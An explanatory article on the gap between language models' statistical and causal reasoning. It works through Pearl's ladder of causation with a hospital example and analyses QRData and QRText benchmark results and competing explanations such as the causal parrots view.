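# Why language models score higher on statistical questions than on causal ones

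## What separates a statistical question from a causal one

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text from large amounts of it, which lets it answer questions, write code and analyse data. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. On several benchmarks, models answer questions about patterns in data more accurately than questions about what causes what. This gap is harder to explain than to measure, partly because the people who build benchmarks do not all distinguish statistical questions from causal ones in the same way.

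A statistical question is about the pattern or distribution in data, such as a mean, a correlation or a confidence interval (the range of plausible values for a quantity estimated from a sample). A causal question is about what produces what, or what would happen if someone changed something. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the field as the study of the consequences of interventions, and adds that it needs assumptions that an analysis of associations does not need.

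The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into the three levels of a "ladder of causation". Association is about what goes with what, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. Intervention is about what happens if we act, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether it was the aspirin that cured the headache. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) pairs these levels with seeing, doing and imagining.

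### Association

A hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease. Half are severely ill and half mildly. The doctors give a treatment mostly to the patients who look worst, so 80% of the severe cases get it and 20% of the mild ones.

| Group | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 90% |
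| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 80% |

Counting is enough to answer whether treated patients recover more often than untreated ones. Of the 500 treated patients, 200 + 90 = 290 recovered (58%). Of the 500 untreated patients, 40 + 320 = 360 recovered (72%). The recovery rate was 14 percentage points lower among treated patients.

The usual notation for such a figure is P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among the cases where we observe x. Here P(recovery | treated) = 0.58. Someone who knows only that a patient received the treatment should put the chance of recovery at 58%, because a treated patient is probably a severe case.

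Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, distinguishes statistical questions from causal ones by whether their concepts can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. Concepts that can be defined this way, such as correlation and regression, are associational, while influence, effect and confounding are causal because they cannot.

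### Intervention

Now the hospital's director wants to know whether to treat everybody. Dropping the treatment would be a mistake, because the table shows a recovery rate ten percentage points higher for treated patients than for untreated ones, among both severe and mild cases. The overall rates, 58% for treated patients and 72% for untreated ones, are misleading because four fifths of the treated group are severe cases and four fifths of the untreated group are mild. Severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause (treatment) and the outcome (recovery) and so distorts the association between them.

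Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y if someone *set* x for the whole population, as opposed to merely noticing it. To work this out for the hospital, keep the mix of patients as it is in the population, half severe and half mild, and apply the recovery rates for each group:

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60

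So the recovery rate would be 70% if the doctors treated everyone and 60% if they treated no one. Under their present practice, it is 65%. The ten-point difference in average outcome between treating everyone and treating no one is called the average treatment effect. A randomised trial would give the same 70% and 60% without the calculation, because a coin toss would decide who gets the treatment, regardless of severity.

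The general rule behind the calculation is the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summing over the values of the confounder z.

The plain association has the same form but weights each group by P(z | x), its share among the people who got x. The 58% is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.90, and the 70% is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90. Only the weights differ, and the arithmetic is equally easy.

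Knowing which weights to use is harder, because that depends on something outside the table. Suppose the doctors had tossed a coin to decide whom to treat, and a nurse had recorded severity a week *later*. Every count in the table could be the same. But now 80% of the treated patients have become severe cases, against 20% of the untreated, so the treatment is making people worse. Severity is now a step between treatment and outcome, and adjusting for it would hide the harm the director needs to know about. In this version, the right figures are the unadjusted ones, 58% and 72%, and the director should stop the treatment. No statistic computed from the four rows can distinguish the two versions. Pearl states the general principle that every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

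Statisticians have known about this kind of reversal, called Simpson's paradox, since at least 1899. *Ice Cream Doesn’t Cause Drowning*, which presents a benchmark of common mistakes in causal inference, lists the paradox among the pitfalls that models may overlook when tests are too simple.

Confounding can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical drug that helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone took it and 40% if no one did.

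### Counterfactuals

In the first hospital, where the doctors chose whom to treat, one severely ill patient got the treatment and recovered. Would this patient have recovered without it?

We know that this patient recovered under treatment, which is evidence about how robust the patient was to begin with. The patient is therefore not a random severe case, and we can't simply use the table's 40% recovery rate for severe, untreated cases. To include this evidence, Pearl writes P(y_x | x′, y′) for the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

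Even a perfect trial would not show how likely it is that a severe patient who recovered with treatment needed it. Suppose that out of every 100 severe patients, 50 recover with treatment and 40 without. Of the 50, 40 might have recovered anyway, in which case the chance that our patient needed the treatment is 10 in 50, or 20%. Or the treatment might cause all 50 recoveries while preventing recovery in 40 other patients who would have recovered without it, in which case the chance is 100%. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The bounds in Pearl's survey give this same range, 20% to 100%. If the treatment never prevents a recovery, the chance is exactly 20%.

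In general, determining the number requires a structural causal model, which consists of a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and a rule that sets each variable from its direct causes and chance. In the hospital's graph, arrows run from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery and from treatment to recovery. For severe patients, the rule for recovery might use a hidden number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that represents constitution and luck. Under this rule, a treated patient recovers if u is below 0.5, and an untreated patient recovers if u is below 0.4. An intervention on treatment replaces its rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

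A counterfactual takes more work. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, break it into three steps, which for our patient go like this:

1. Abduction, or inferring the hidden state from what happened. The patient recovered under treatment, so u is below 0.5.
2. Intervention. Switch the treatment off and keep u as it was.
3. Prediction. The patient now recovers only if u is below 0.4, which has a probability of 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. So there is a 20% chance that the treatment was needed.

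If the rule were instead that untreated patients recover when u is above 0.6, every recovery rate in the table would stay the same, but the 20% would become 100%. When the whole model is known, the answer is a single number. In the drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have lived had they taken the drug.

Vashishtha and colleagues point out that many test questions in counterfactual wording leave out the abduction step. If a question gives the value of u as 0.45 and asks what would have happened without treatment, the model has no hidden value to infer and only needs to apply the rule with the treatment off. This is an intervention question worded as a counterfactual, so a high score on it is weak evidence about counterfactual reasoning.

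### When the data can answer

A causal quantity is identifiable if one can compute it from the available data and the assumed causal structure. In Pearl's formal definition, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data must also give the same value for the quantity. The average treatment effect in the first hospital is identifiable if severity is the only confounder and the hospital recorded it. The counterfactual about the single patient is not identifiable unless one assumes more, for example that the treatment never does harm.

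Without the severity column, the treatment effect can't be calculated from the data. We would know only that 290 of the 500 treated patients and 360 of the 500 untreated patients recovered. If the doctors had also treated the untreated 500, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so the recovery rate with everyone treated could be anywhere from 29% to 79%. By the same reasoning, the rate with no one treated could be anywhere from 36% to 86%. The average treatment effect could therefore be anywhere from −57 to +43 percentage points, and adding a million more patients would not narrow that range.

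When the causal graph does not identify the target of a question, the correct response is to decline to give a number. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark for models that analyse data by writing code, gives credit only for abstaining in such cases. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes each step up the causal ladder as needing strictly stronger assumptions or data, and Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level almost never settle questions at the next.

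All of this takes the arrows as given. Causal discovery means working out which variables cause which, for instance whether severity led to treatment or treatment to severity. Data can sometimes help, because a graph with missing arrows implies that certain variables should be unrelated, and one can check whether they are. But the hospital's graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, and Pearl points out that such a graph has no testable implications. Choosing between the two hospital stories therefore requires some knowledge of hospitals.

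### Two contrasts in the benchmarks

When models do worse on a benchmark's causal questions, the comparison may be between statistical and causal inference from data, or between association and intervention on the ladder of causation. People easily confuse these two comparisons.

In *Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare statistical and causal inference from data using QRData, a benchmark of 411 questions with accompanying data sheets. A typical statistical question is to find a 95% confidence interval for the mean of a column, while a typical causal one is to find the average treatment effect of one column on another. The sheets average about 15,000 rows and 46 columns, so both kinds of question require the model to navigate a file, choose a method and calculate correctly.

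*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts its questions by rung, with correlation under association and the average treatment effect under intervention. A test can contrast the two kinds of question without a data file. It could print the four recovery rates and the group sizes in the question itself, then ask once for the 58% and once for the 70%. Leban and colleagues observe that causal reasoning benchmarks are often purely symbolic in this way.

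A model can do well on one contrast and badly on the other. A model that can apply the adjustment formula and multiply fractions will get both the 58% and the 70% right, and so show no gap between association and intervention. Given a raw file with 46 columns, though, the same model may never identify severity as the column to adjust for, even while it computes means and confidence intervals without trouble. Conversely, a model that runs a standard estimation package on every file may land within the 3% margin that Liu and colleagues allow on numerical answers, but still answer 58% when asked in plain words what would happen if the hospital treated everyone.

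Causal discovery further complicates the comparison because benchmarks classify it differently. In QRData, Liu and colleagues count it as causal, with questions such as whether headache causes groin pain, the reverse, or neither. Chen and colleagues place it below association, as "Rung 0". Poor performance on discovery therefore lowers the causal score in QRData but does not affect a comparison of association with intervention on Chen and colleagues' benchmark. Leban and colleagues come closest to joining the two contrasts, since their tasks cover all three rungs and belong to scenes that include a data table.

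Interpreting any of these scores also requires a random baseline, which is the score expected from guessing at random among the answers offered. This baseline may differ between statistical and causal questions.

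## The main comparison: statistical and causal questions in QRData

QRData tests the same models on statistical and causal questions about real data files. The best model, GPT-4 with a tool for running code, answered 78.9% of the statistical questions and 46.8% of the causal ones correctly. Random guessing would have scored 15.0% and 27.2%, respectively.

Liu and colleagues took the 411 questions from two textbooks, an online course and five research datasets, which together supplied 195 data files. Of the questions, 142 are statistical and 269 are causal. The set has 248 multiple-choice questions and 163 that require a numerical answer. Numerical answers have a 3% margin because different ways of estimating a causal effect give slightly different results.

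### What the questions ask

| Source | Questions | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenIntro Statistics* (textbook) | 112 | Intervals, tests, regressions |
| *Quantitative Social Science* (textbook) | 35 | Regressions on social data |
| *Causal Inference for the Brave and True* (online course) | 24 | Choosing confounders, estimating effects |
| Neuropathic pain diagnosis | 100 | Which condition causes which |
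| Flow cytometry | 50 | Which protein signal causes which |
| Arctic sea ice | 50 | Which climate variable causes which |
| Infant Health and Development Program | 30 | Size of a treatment effect |
| Jobs | 10 | Size of a treatment effect |

The pain, cytometry and sea-ice datasets supply 200 causal discovery questions, about three quarters of all the causal ones. So the causal score in QRData mostly measures how well a model can tell whether one variable causes another, and in which direction. Another 40 ask for the size of a treatment effect, and the remaining 29 come from the teaching material.

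Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference between statistical and causal questions with a single file from the Infant Health and Development Program, a study of whether home visits from specialist doctors raised the cognitive test scores of premature infants. Column t records whether a child got the visits, column y holds the test score, and columns x1 to x25 hold measurements of the children and their mothers.

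The statistical question asks for a 95% confidence interval for the population mean of y. The model must read the file, calculate the sample mean and margin of error, and check that the usual conditions hold (independent observations, a large enough sample). With n children and a standard deviation of s, the interval is roughly the sample mean ± 1.96 × s/√n.

The causal question asks for the average treatment effect of t on y, and the solution again has four steps:

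1. Print the first rows to see how the file is laid out.
2. Build a causal model with t as the treatment, y as the outcome and x1 to x25 as common causes of both.
3. Estimate the effect by propensity score weighting. The result is 4.02.
4. Test the estimate by adding a column of random numbers as if it were another confounder. The estimate should not move, and it stays at 4.02.

A propensity score, e(x), is the probability that someone with characteristics x gets the treatment. Weighting by it means counting each treated case 1/e(x) times and each untreated case 1/(1 − e(x)) times:

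ATE = (1/n) Σ [ t·y / e(x) − (1 − t)·y / (1 − e(x)) ]

In the hospital where doctors favoured the sickest patients, the propensity score is 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones. The 400 treated severe patients therefore count 1.25 times each and the 100 treated mild patients count 5 times each, which gives each group a total weight of 500. Weighted recoveries are 200 × 1.25 + 90 × 5 = 700 out of 1,000, or 70%, the same as the adjustment formula gave.

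The data description for this question states that x1 to x25 are the confounders, so the model does not have to decide what to adjust for, which was the hardest part of the hospital example. It still has to know of a suitable method and how to run it. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), a later benchmark built around the distinction between identification and estimation, points out that QRData does not evaluate the two separately. A wrong number lowers the score by the same amount whether the model adjusted for the wrong columns or made a coding error.

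Some of the statistical questions are much easier than calculating a confidence interval. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), a study of AI help with claims of racial bias in sentencing, reprints one about a randomised trial of acupuncture for migraine. The trial had 43 patients in the treatment group and 46 in the control group. The question asks which group had the higher percentage free of pain after 24 hours, which takes two divisions to work out. The answer is the treatment group, as most people would guess without opening the data file.

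A typical causal discovery question is harder to get hold of. One asks about radiculopathy, a problem with a nerve root in the spine: does it cause radiculopathy at another given place, is it the other way round, or is there no causal relationship? The correct answer is that there is none. GPT-4 counted the patients who had both conditions, divided that count by the number with each condition, and chose a direction by comparing the two fractions. But both fractions have the same numerator, so comparing them only reveals which condition is rarer. (Without the data, GPT-4 got this question right.)

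### Scores by method

Liu and colleagues tried several ways of prompting the models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model receives as much of the data sheet as fits into its input and reasons in words, but cannot run code. In program-of-thoughts prompting, it receives the first ten rows and writes one Python program, whose output becomes the answer. ReAct prompting lets the model alternate between reasoning and running code for up to ten steps, so it can use each result or error message to choose its next step. OpenAI's code interpreter is a built-in version of the same loop, available only for the GPT models.

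These are results for models of 2023 and early 2024. The GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 versions date from November 2023. The main rows, in percent:

| Method | Model | Overall | Statistical | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 23.0 | 15.0 | 27.2 |
| Chain of thought | Gemini-Pro | 31.9 | 25.4 | 35.3 |
| Chain of thought | GPT-4 | 36.5 | 24.6 | 42.8 |
| Program of thoughts | Deepseek-coder (6.7B) | 37.0 | 45.8 | 32.3 |
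| Program of thoughts | Gemini-Pro | 26.8 | 39.4 | 20.1 |
| Program of thoughts | GPT-4 | 49.1 | 72.5 | 36.8 |
| ReAct | Gemini-Pro | 38.9 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| ReAct | GPT-4 | 57.4 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
| Code interpreter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.4 | 60.6 | 31.2 |
| Code interpreter | GPT-4 | 57.9 | 78.9 | 46.8 |
| Graduate students (50 questions) | – | 76.0 | 88.8 | 68.8 |

With the code interpreter, GPT-4's raw gap between statistical and causal questions is 32 percentage points. Sampling error can't explain this gap, since its 95% confidence interval, based on 142 and 269 questions, runs from about 23 to 41 points.

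But the size of the gap depends heavily on the method. GPT-4 got 236 questions right with ReAct and 238 with the code interpreter, yet with ReAct the gap was only 18 points. With chain-of-thought prompting the gap reversed, and GPT-4 did 18 points better on causal questions. A model that can't run code is very unlikely to calculate a regression over thousands of rows correctly, and GPT-4 got only 4.9% of the numerical questions right with chain-of-thought prompting. Most of the statistical questions need a numerical answer, while most of the causal ones are multiple choice.

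Liu and colleagues conclude that models are better at statistical than at causal reasoning. They base this on the claim that every model beats random guessing by a wider margin on statistical questions. The claim holds for every row in their table except GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting, which scores 9.6 points above guessing on statistical questions and 15.6 points above it on causal ones.

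Since the answer format matters so much, it would help to know the scores for each format separately. Liu and colleagues do not print that breakdown, but their percentages are precise enough to reconstruct it. For GPT-4 with the code interpreter, the counts work out like this:

| | Statistical | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 37 of 43 (86%) | 104 of 205 (51%) |
| Numerical | 75 of 99 (76%) | 22 of 64 (34%) |

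The gap therefore appears in both formats, and it is slightly larger among the numerical questions, where guessing is unlikely to help. All 200 causal discovery questions are multiple choice, so none of the numerical questions test discovery. GPT-4 therefore had trouble not only with identifying which variable causes which, but also with estimating how large an effect was, where it got about two thirds of the questions wrong.

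Some of those failures may be due to the marking. A treatment effect, unlike a mean, has many defensible estimators, and their results may differ by more than 3%. In the infant health example, an answer has to fall between 3.90 and 4.14, and a competent analyst who picked a different estimator could get a result outside that range. The marking seems unlikely to explain a difference between 76% and 34%, but nobody has published how many of the wrong answers were near misses.

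### How people did

Three graduate students who had taken courses in quantitative reasoning answered a random sample of 50 questions, and at least two of them answered each question. They could run Python and look up concepts online, but could not search for the questions themselves. They scored 88.8% on the statistical questions and 68.8% on the causal ones.

People who know the subject therefore show a gap too, of 20 points, which suggests that QRData's causal questions are harder. Liu and colleagues report that 71% of the students' errors were on causal discovery questions, and explain that even state-of-the-art causal discovery algorithms cannot fully solve the task. This fits the earlier point that data often don't show which of two variables causes the other. For some of these questions the data file may not contain the answer, so the students would have had to rely on what they knew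 about spines or sea ice.

The causal questions were harder, but that explains only part of GPT-4's lower score on them, since it trailed the students by 10 points on statistical questions and by 22 on causal ones. This comparison is rough, because a random sample of 50 questions would contain only about 17 statistical ones, and GPT-4's scores are for the full set.

### The same comparison without data files

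Models may do badly on the causal questions because of the data files, which might be messier or require the model to use more columns. To check this, Liu and colleagues built a companion benchmark, QRText, whose questions contain all the information needed to answer them. It has 100 statistical questions, all from *OpenIntro Statistics*, and 190 causal questions from two existing benchmarks of causal reasoning in text, 94 from CLadder and 96 from Corr2Cause.

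The Corr2Cause questions list correlations between variables and ask what causal relationship follows. The CLadder questions each describe a small imaginary world. In one of them, obesity and smoking each affect both diabetes and lifespan, diabetes affects lifespan, and nobody has recorded who smokes. The probability of a long life is 66% for people of normal weight and 56% for obese people. The task is to find the average treatment effect of obesity on lifespan.

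Smoking looks like a confounder, but in this world it has no influence on obesity, so it does not distort the comparison. Diabetes is a step between obesity and lifespan, like severity in the second hospital story, and adjusting for it would be a mistake. The right answer is the plain difference, 0.56 − 0.66 = −0.10. (A model that ignored the causal story and just subtracted would also get this one right.)

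GPT-4's scores on QRText, in percent:

| Method | Statistical | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.8 | 25.3 |
| Chain of thought | 76.0 | 39.5 |
| Program of thoughts | 86.0 | 44.7 |
| ReAct | 86.0 | 42.1 |
| Code interpreter | 89.0 | 44.2 |

When the numbers were given in the question instead of in data files, the gap for GPT-4 with the code interpreter grew from 32 points to 45, so reading data files does not cause the gap. The reversal under chain-of-thought prompting disappeared. GPT-4 could now do most of the statistics without code, and its statistical score rose from 24.6% to 76.0%.

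Working with data files does lower models' accuracy somewhat. When Liu and colleagues examined 50 of GPT-4's wrong answers on QRData, they attributed 34% to data handling errors, such as picking the wrong column. On questions from *OpenIntro Statistics* alone, models did 6% better on average when the question was given as text. But removing the files helped on statistical questions and hardly changed GPT-4's causal score.

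QRText is limited as evidence because its causal questions differ from QRData's in more than the absence of data files. Most of QRData's concern real conditions and measurements, where background knowledge helps, while QRText's require formal deductions about correlations and imaginary worlds. Liu and colleagues also left out CLadder's association questions, keeping only those about interventions and counterfactuals. Both benchmarks show a large gap, but its cause could differ between them.

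### Later scores

Researchers have kept using QRData, mostly as one of several tests for systems that analyse data, but they have also found faults in it. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, removed 18 causal discovery questions in which the supposed cause and effect were the same item, so the options made no sense. The faulty questions could have shifted the original result only a little. Without them, GPT-4's causal score would be between 43% and 50%, depending on how many of the 18 it got right.

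In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used QRData to test DataMind, their family of small models trained to analyse data. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in cleaning the benchmark. They dropped invalid questions, then every question that at least three of five frontier models could answer without seeing the data. Their version should therefore be harder than the original.

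| Study | Version of QRData | System | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original | GPT-4, code interpreter | 57.9 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 18 questions removed | o3-mini, average over prompts | 60.2 |
| Qiao and colleagues | QRData | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.8 |
| Qiao and colleagues | QRData | DataMind-14B | 62.0 |
| Nie and colleagues | Filtered | GPT-4o | 60.2 |
| Nie and colleagues | Filtered | GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 60.2 |
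| Nie and colleagues | Filtered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4 |
| Nie and colleagues | Filtered | Kimi K2 | 63.7 |

Comparisons between the studies are unreliable. GPT-4o scored around 50% in the tests by Zeng and colleagues and 60% on the supposedly harder questions that Nie and colleagues kept, so the surrounding software and the marking can matter as much as the model. Nie and colleagues, though, tested every model under the same conditions, and GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4o, which is more than a year older. One possible reason is that, for many of the remaining questions, the data do not determine the answer or the reference answer is wrong. The students' score of 76% may have a similar explanation.

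One later study, *Causal Agent based on Large Language Model* (Han, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), does report causal scores. It gave models ready-made software for causal discovery and effect estimation, and tested them on QRData's causal questions. GPT-3.5 scored 52.4% with these tools, compared with 31.2% with the code interpreter in the original study. GLM-4-Plus, a stronger model, scored 57.3%. Both scores are higher than GPT-4's best causal score of 51.3%, but neither has a matching statistical score, so we can't tell whether the gap narrowed.

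Separate statistical and causal scores don't seem to exist for any model newer than those in the original study, and they can't be calculated from the overall scores. For example, DataMind-14B's overall score of 62.0% is 255 correct answers out of 411. If it got every statistical question right, its causal score was 42%, lower than GPT-4's. If its statistical score was the same as GPT-4's, its causal score was 53%.

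## Three explanations of the gap

QRData shows that GPT-4 did worse on causal questions than on statistical ones, but it doesn't show why. One explanation is that language models learn associations and repeat causal statements from their training text, without reasoning about causes. Another is that part of the gap comes from the tests, because causal and statistical questions differ in more than their subject. A third, more optimistic explanation is that causal questions need more steps, and that models will manage those steps given enough training, longer reasoning and the right tools. More than one of these explanations could be true.

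### Associations and repeated facts

Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that he believed systems cannot do if they learn only associations. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which is the mathematical argument for such a limit.

The theorem concerns whether the facts at one level of the ladder of causation determine those at the next. At the level of association, the facts about a structural causal model are the full distribution of its observed variables. If every other causal model with the same distribution also gave the same answers about interventions, the second level would "collapse" into the first, and correlations would be enough to settle every question about interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this never happens, because there is always another model that has the same distribution but implies a different result for some intervention. Counterfactuals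 can collapse into interventions, but only in exceptional cases, which have probability zero when a causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution. Answering a question at one level therefore takes knowledge from that level or a higher one, no matter how much lower-level data or computing time is available.

Their example needs only two coin tosses per patient. In world A, the first coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment and the second decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In world B, patients get the treatment if their two coins match, and the outcomes are as follows:

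| Coins | Treated? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heads, tails | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tails, heads | No | No | Yes |
| Tails, tails | Yes | No | No |

The records from the two worlds look identical. In both, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover, which makes the treatment look useless. But treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50% in world A and raise it to 75% in world B, where the only patients who need the treatment never get it. A system with only the records can't determine which world they came from.

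Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that when language models answer causal questions correctly, it is because their training text contained the answers. For example, one could work out that temperature falls with altitude from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges, or look it up on Wikipedia, which is part of the text that models learn from. A model learns the sentence stating this fact as another pattern of words, one that tends to occur with questions about altitude and temperature.

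They make this precise with another example. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79, presumably because rich countries have more of both. A simplified version uses three fair coins, one each for wealth, chocolate and prizes. A country eats a lot of chocolate if the wealth and chocolate coins both land heads, and it wins many prizes if the wealth and prize coins both do. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half do, since all of them are rich. If every country were made to eat a lot of chocolate, a quarter would still win many prizes.

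Data on chocolate and prizes alone can't establish that last figure. But suppose a second source of data shows the causal graph itself, with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to prizes. No arrow runs from chocolate to prizes, so the figure must be a quarter. Zečević and colleagues call such a source a "meta" structural causal model, because observing it answers intervention questions about another model. Text by people who know what causes what would be a source of this kind.

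According to the "causal parrot" conjecture, a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact appeared in its training data and giving it as the answer minimises the training error. Such a model should do well on causes that people often write about, but it should also repeat common falsehoods and have no general causal skill to apply to new problems.

Zečević and colleagues accept that they have not proved this. To do so, they would have to identify the sources of the causal facts in the training data and show that repeating those facts minimises the training error, and they regard both as close to infeasible. They could only test whether models give the expected facts as answers, and the results are mixed. GPT-3's answers about which variables cause which changed a good deal when the question was reworded, as one might expect from a system that matches phrases. But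 GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about chains of causes with invented names such as "Quab" and "Blaong". It can hardly have memorised the answers to these, and even if it learned from text how chains of causes work in general, applying a general rule to new content goes beyond reciting facts from the training data.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that current models are capable only of the first of two levels of causal reasoning. These levels are inspired by the psychology book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and are not the levels of Pearl's ladder. Level-1 reasoning is fast, suits simple cases, and retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters and the text it is given. Level-2 reasoning is slower and deduces causal knowledge, including knowledge that is new to the model.

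A language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, but the order of words in a sentence need not match the order of causes in the world. A writer may mention an effect, such as a child learning programming at home, before its cause, the rain that closed the school. Chi and colleagues conclude from this that training on word order makes models good at reusing familiar causal statements and poor at working out unfamiliar ones.

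This argument seems a weak explanation of the gap. A model has the whole question before it answers, whatever order the facts came in. A statistician writing a report from left to right faces much the same constraint. The argument would also apply to calculations, where the order of words differs from the order of steps, yet models do fairly well at confidence intervals.

Chi and colleagues also make an empirical argument. They reasoned that models relying on recall should do worse on questions about events after their training ended, and tested this with news articles from 2024. Their claim covers only questions posed in words about a single cause and a single effect, not numerical tasks such as estimating a treatment effect. Even if they are right, that would not directly explain why GPT-4 got two thirds of QRData's numerical causal questions wrong.

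### From the theorem to language models

The causal hierarchy theorem is correct, but it applies to what can be inferred from observations of a system. Language models learn from text that includes information from the second and third levels of the ladder, such as reports of clinical trials, repair manuals and arguments about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" in the theorem, and their parrot argument depends on it.

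Pearl has come to accept this too. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether AI programs were still stuck on the first level, as the two had written in a 2018 book. Pearl said no, because "text may contain information on levels two and three". He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on a captain's signal would have lived if one of the soldiers had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT explained that the other soldier's shot would have been enough to kill him, and Pearl gave the answer an A+.

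He still didn't think ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. He expected that someone who gave it a problem about inoculations with the same structure would have to prompt it from scratch. According to a summary of a later conversation, *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he described the output of language models as a "salad of rumors". This is close to the parrot view, but it is now a prediction about how models behave that could turn out false, rather than a consequence of the theorem. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, go further and consider Pearl's earlier criticism of AI refuted, though they still see value in giving machines an explicit engine for causal inference.

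In a related reply, a commenter in the online discussion *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind* points out that much text records what people knew, what they decided to do and what happened next. A learner can get causal information from such records without acting itself.

The theorem also doesn't rule out correct causal answers when the prompt supplies the missing causal knowledge. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of their field is about drawing causal conclusions from observations plus assumptions. QRText's questions include all the information needed to answer them, so missing information can't explain GPT-4's low causal score there. The theorem is more relevant to QRData's causal discovery questions, but there its limit applies to people too.

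*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) makes the argument from training more carefully, using mathematics. It compares how much information is needed to specify all the correct answers at different levels. For certain families of causal systems, a fixed amount is enough for all questions about observations, regardless of the number of variables, but the amount needed for questions about interventions grows with the square of that number. A model could therefore learn to predict observations perfectly while learning almost nothing about interventions. The result concerns worst cases and training on observations alone, so it shows only that good prediction can occur without causal competence. Whether training on human text produces causal competence is an empirical question.

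The theorem does establish that it is a mistake to answer a causal question with evidence that only supports an association, for example by giving the hospital director 58% instead of 70%. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, call this "rung collapse." People make this mistake too, so finding it in a model's answer doesn't show that the model could not have done better.

### Learning from other people's experiments

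Zečević and colleagues wrote that "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess". In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) responded directly to this claim and to Pearl's older claim that a training objective that refers only to observed data cannot lift a system above association. They asked whether a system could learn to experiment only by studying someone else's experiments.

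They first trained a small neural network to imitate an expert in a simulated task with five variables, A to E. Each round had a new causal graph. The expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then chose the best intervention to raise a target variable. D had no direct or indirect influence on E in any training graph, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test graphs.

The network could now run its own experiments, and it earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. So it had learned a method for finding out which variables affect which, rather than memorising the answers, and it applied that method to a causal link it had never seen.

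Lampinen and colleagues then tried a language model, Chinchilla, which had learned only to predict the next word. They described a game with objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. The player wins by picking the object that is unique in one of these features, but isn't told which feature matters. Before choosing, the player can experiment by altering objects and checking which ones bring a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two, say colour or shape. The test was a game in which texture mattered. Chinchilla could solve it only if the worked examples included explanations and reasoning.

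Lampinen and colleagues argue that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental data when someone only reads the paper, and that this is also true when the reader is a language model. This seems right, and together with the results it refutes the strict version of the parrot argument, according to which nothing generalises.

That setup differs greatly from QRData, though. The causal graphs were small, and the researchers had picked the worked examples that performed best on the two familiar features. More importantly, the networks had to intervene during the test, because watching the variables was not enough. A model with a QRData file can't give the treatment to different infants. It has to reason from fixed data and background knowledge, which Lampinen and colleagues did not test.

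### Differences between the tests

The statistical and causal scores come from different questions. If the causal questions are lower in quality, or harder for reasons unrelated to causation, a model with no particular weakness in causal reasoning will still score lower on them.

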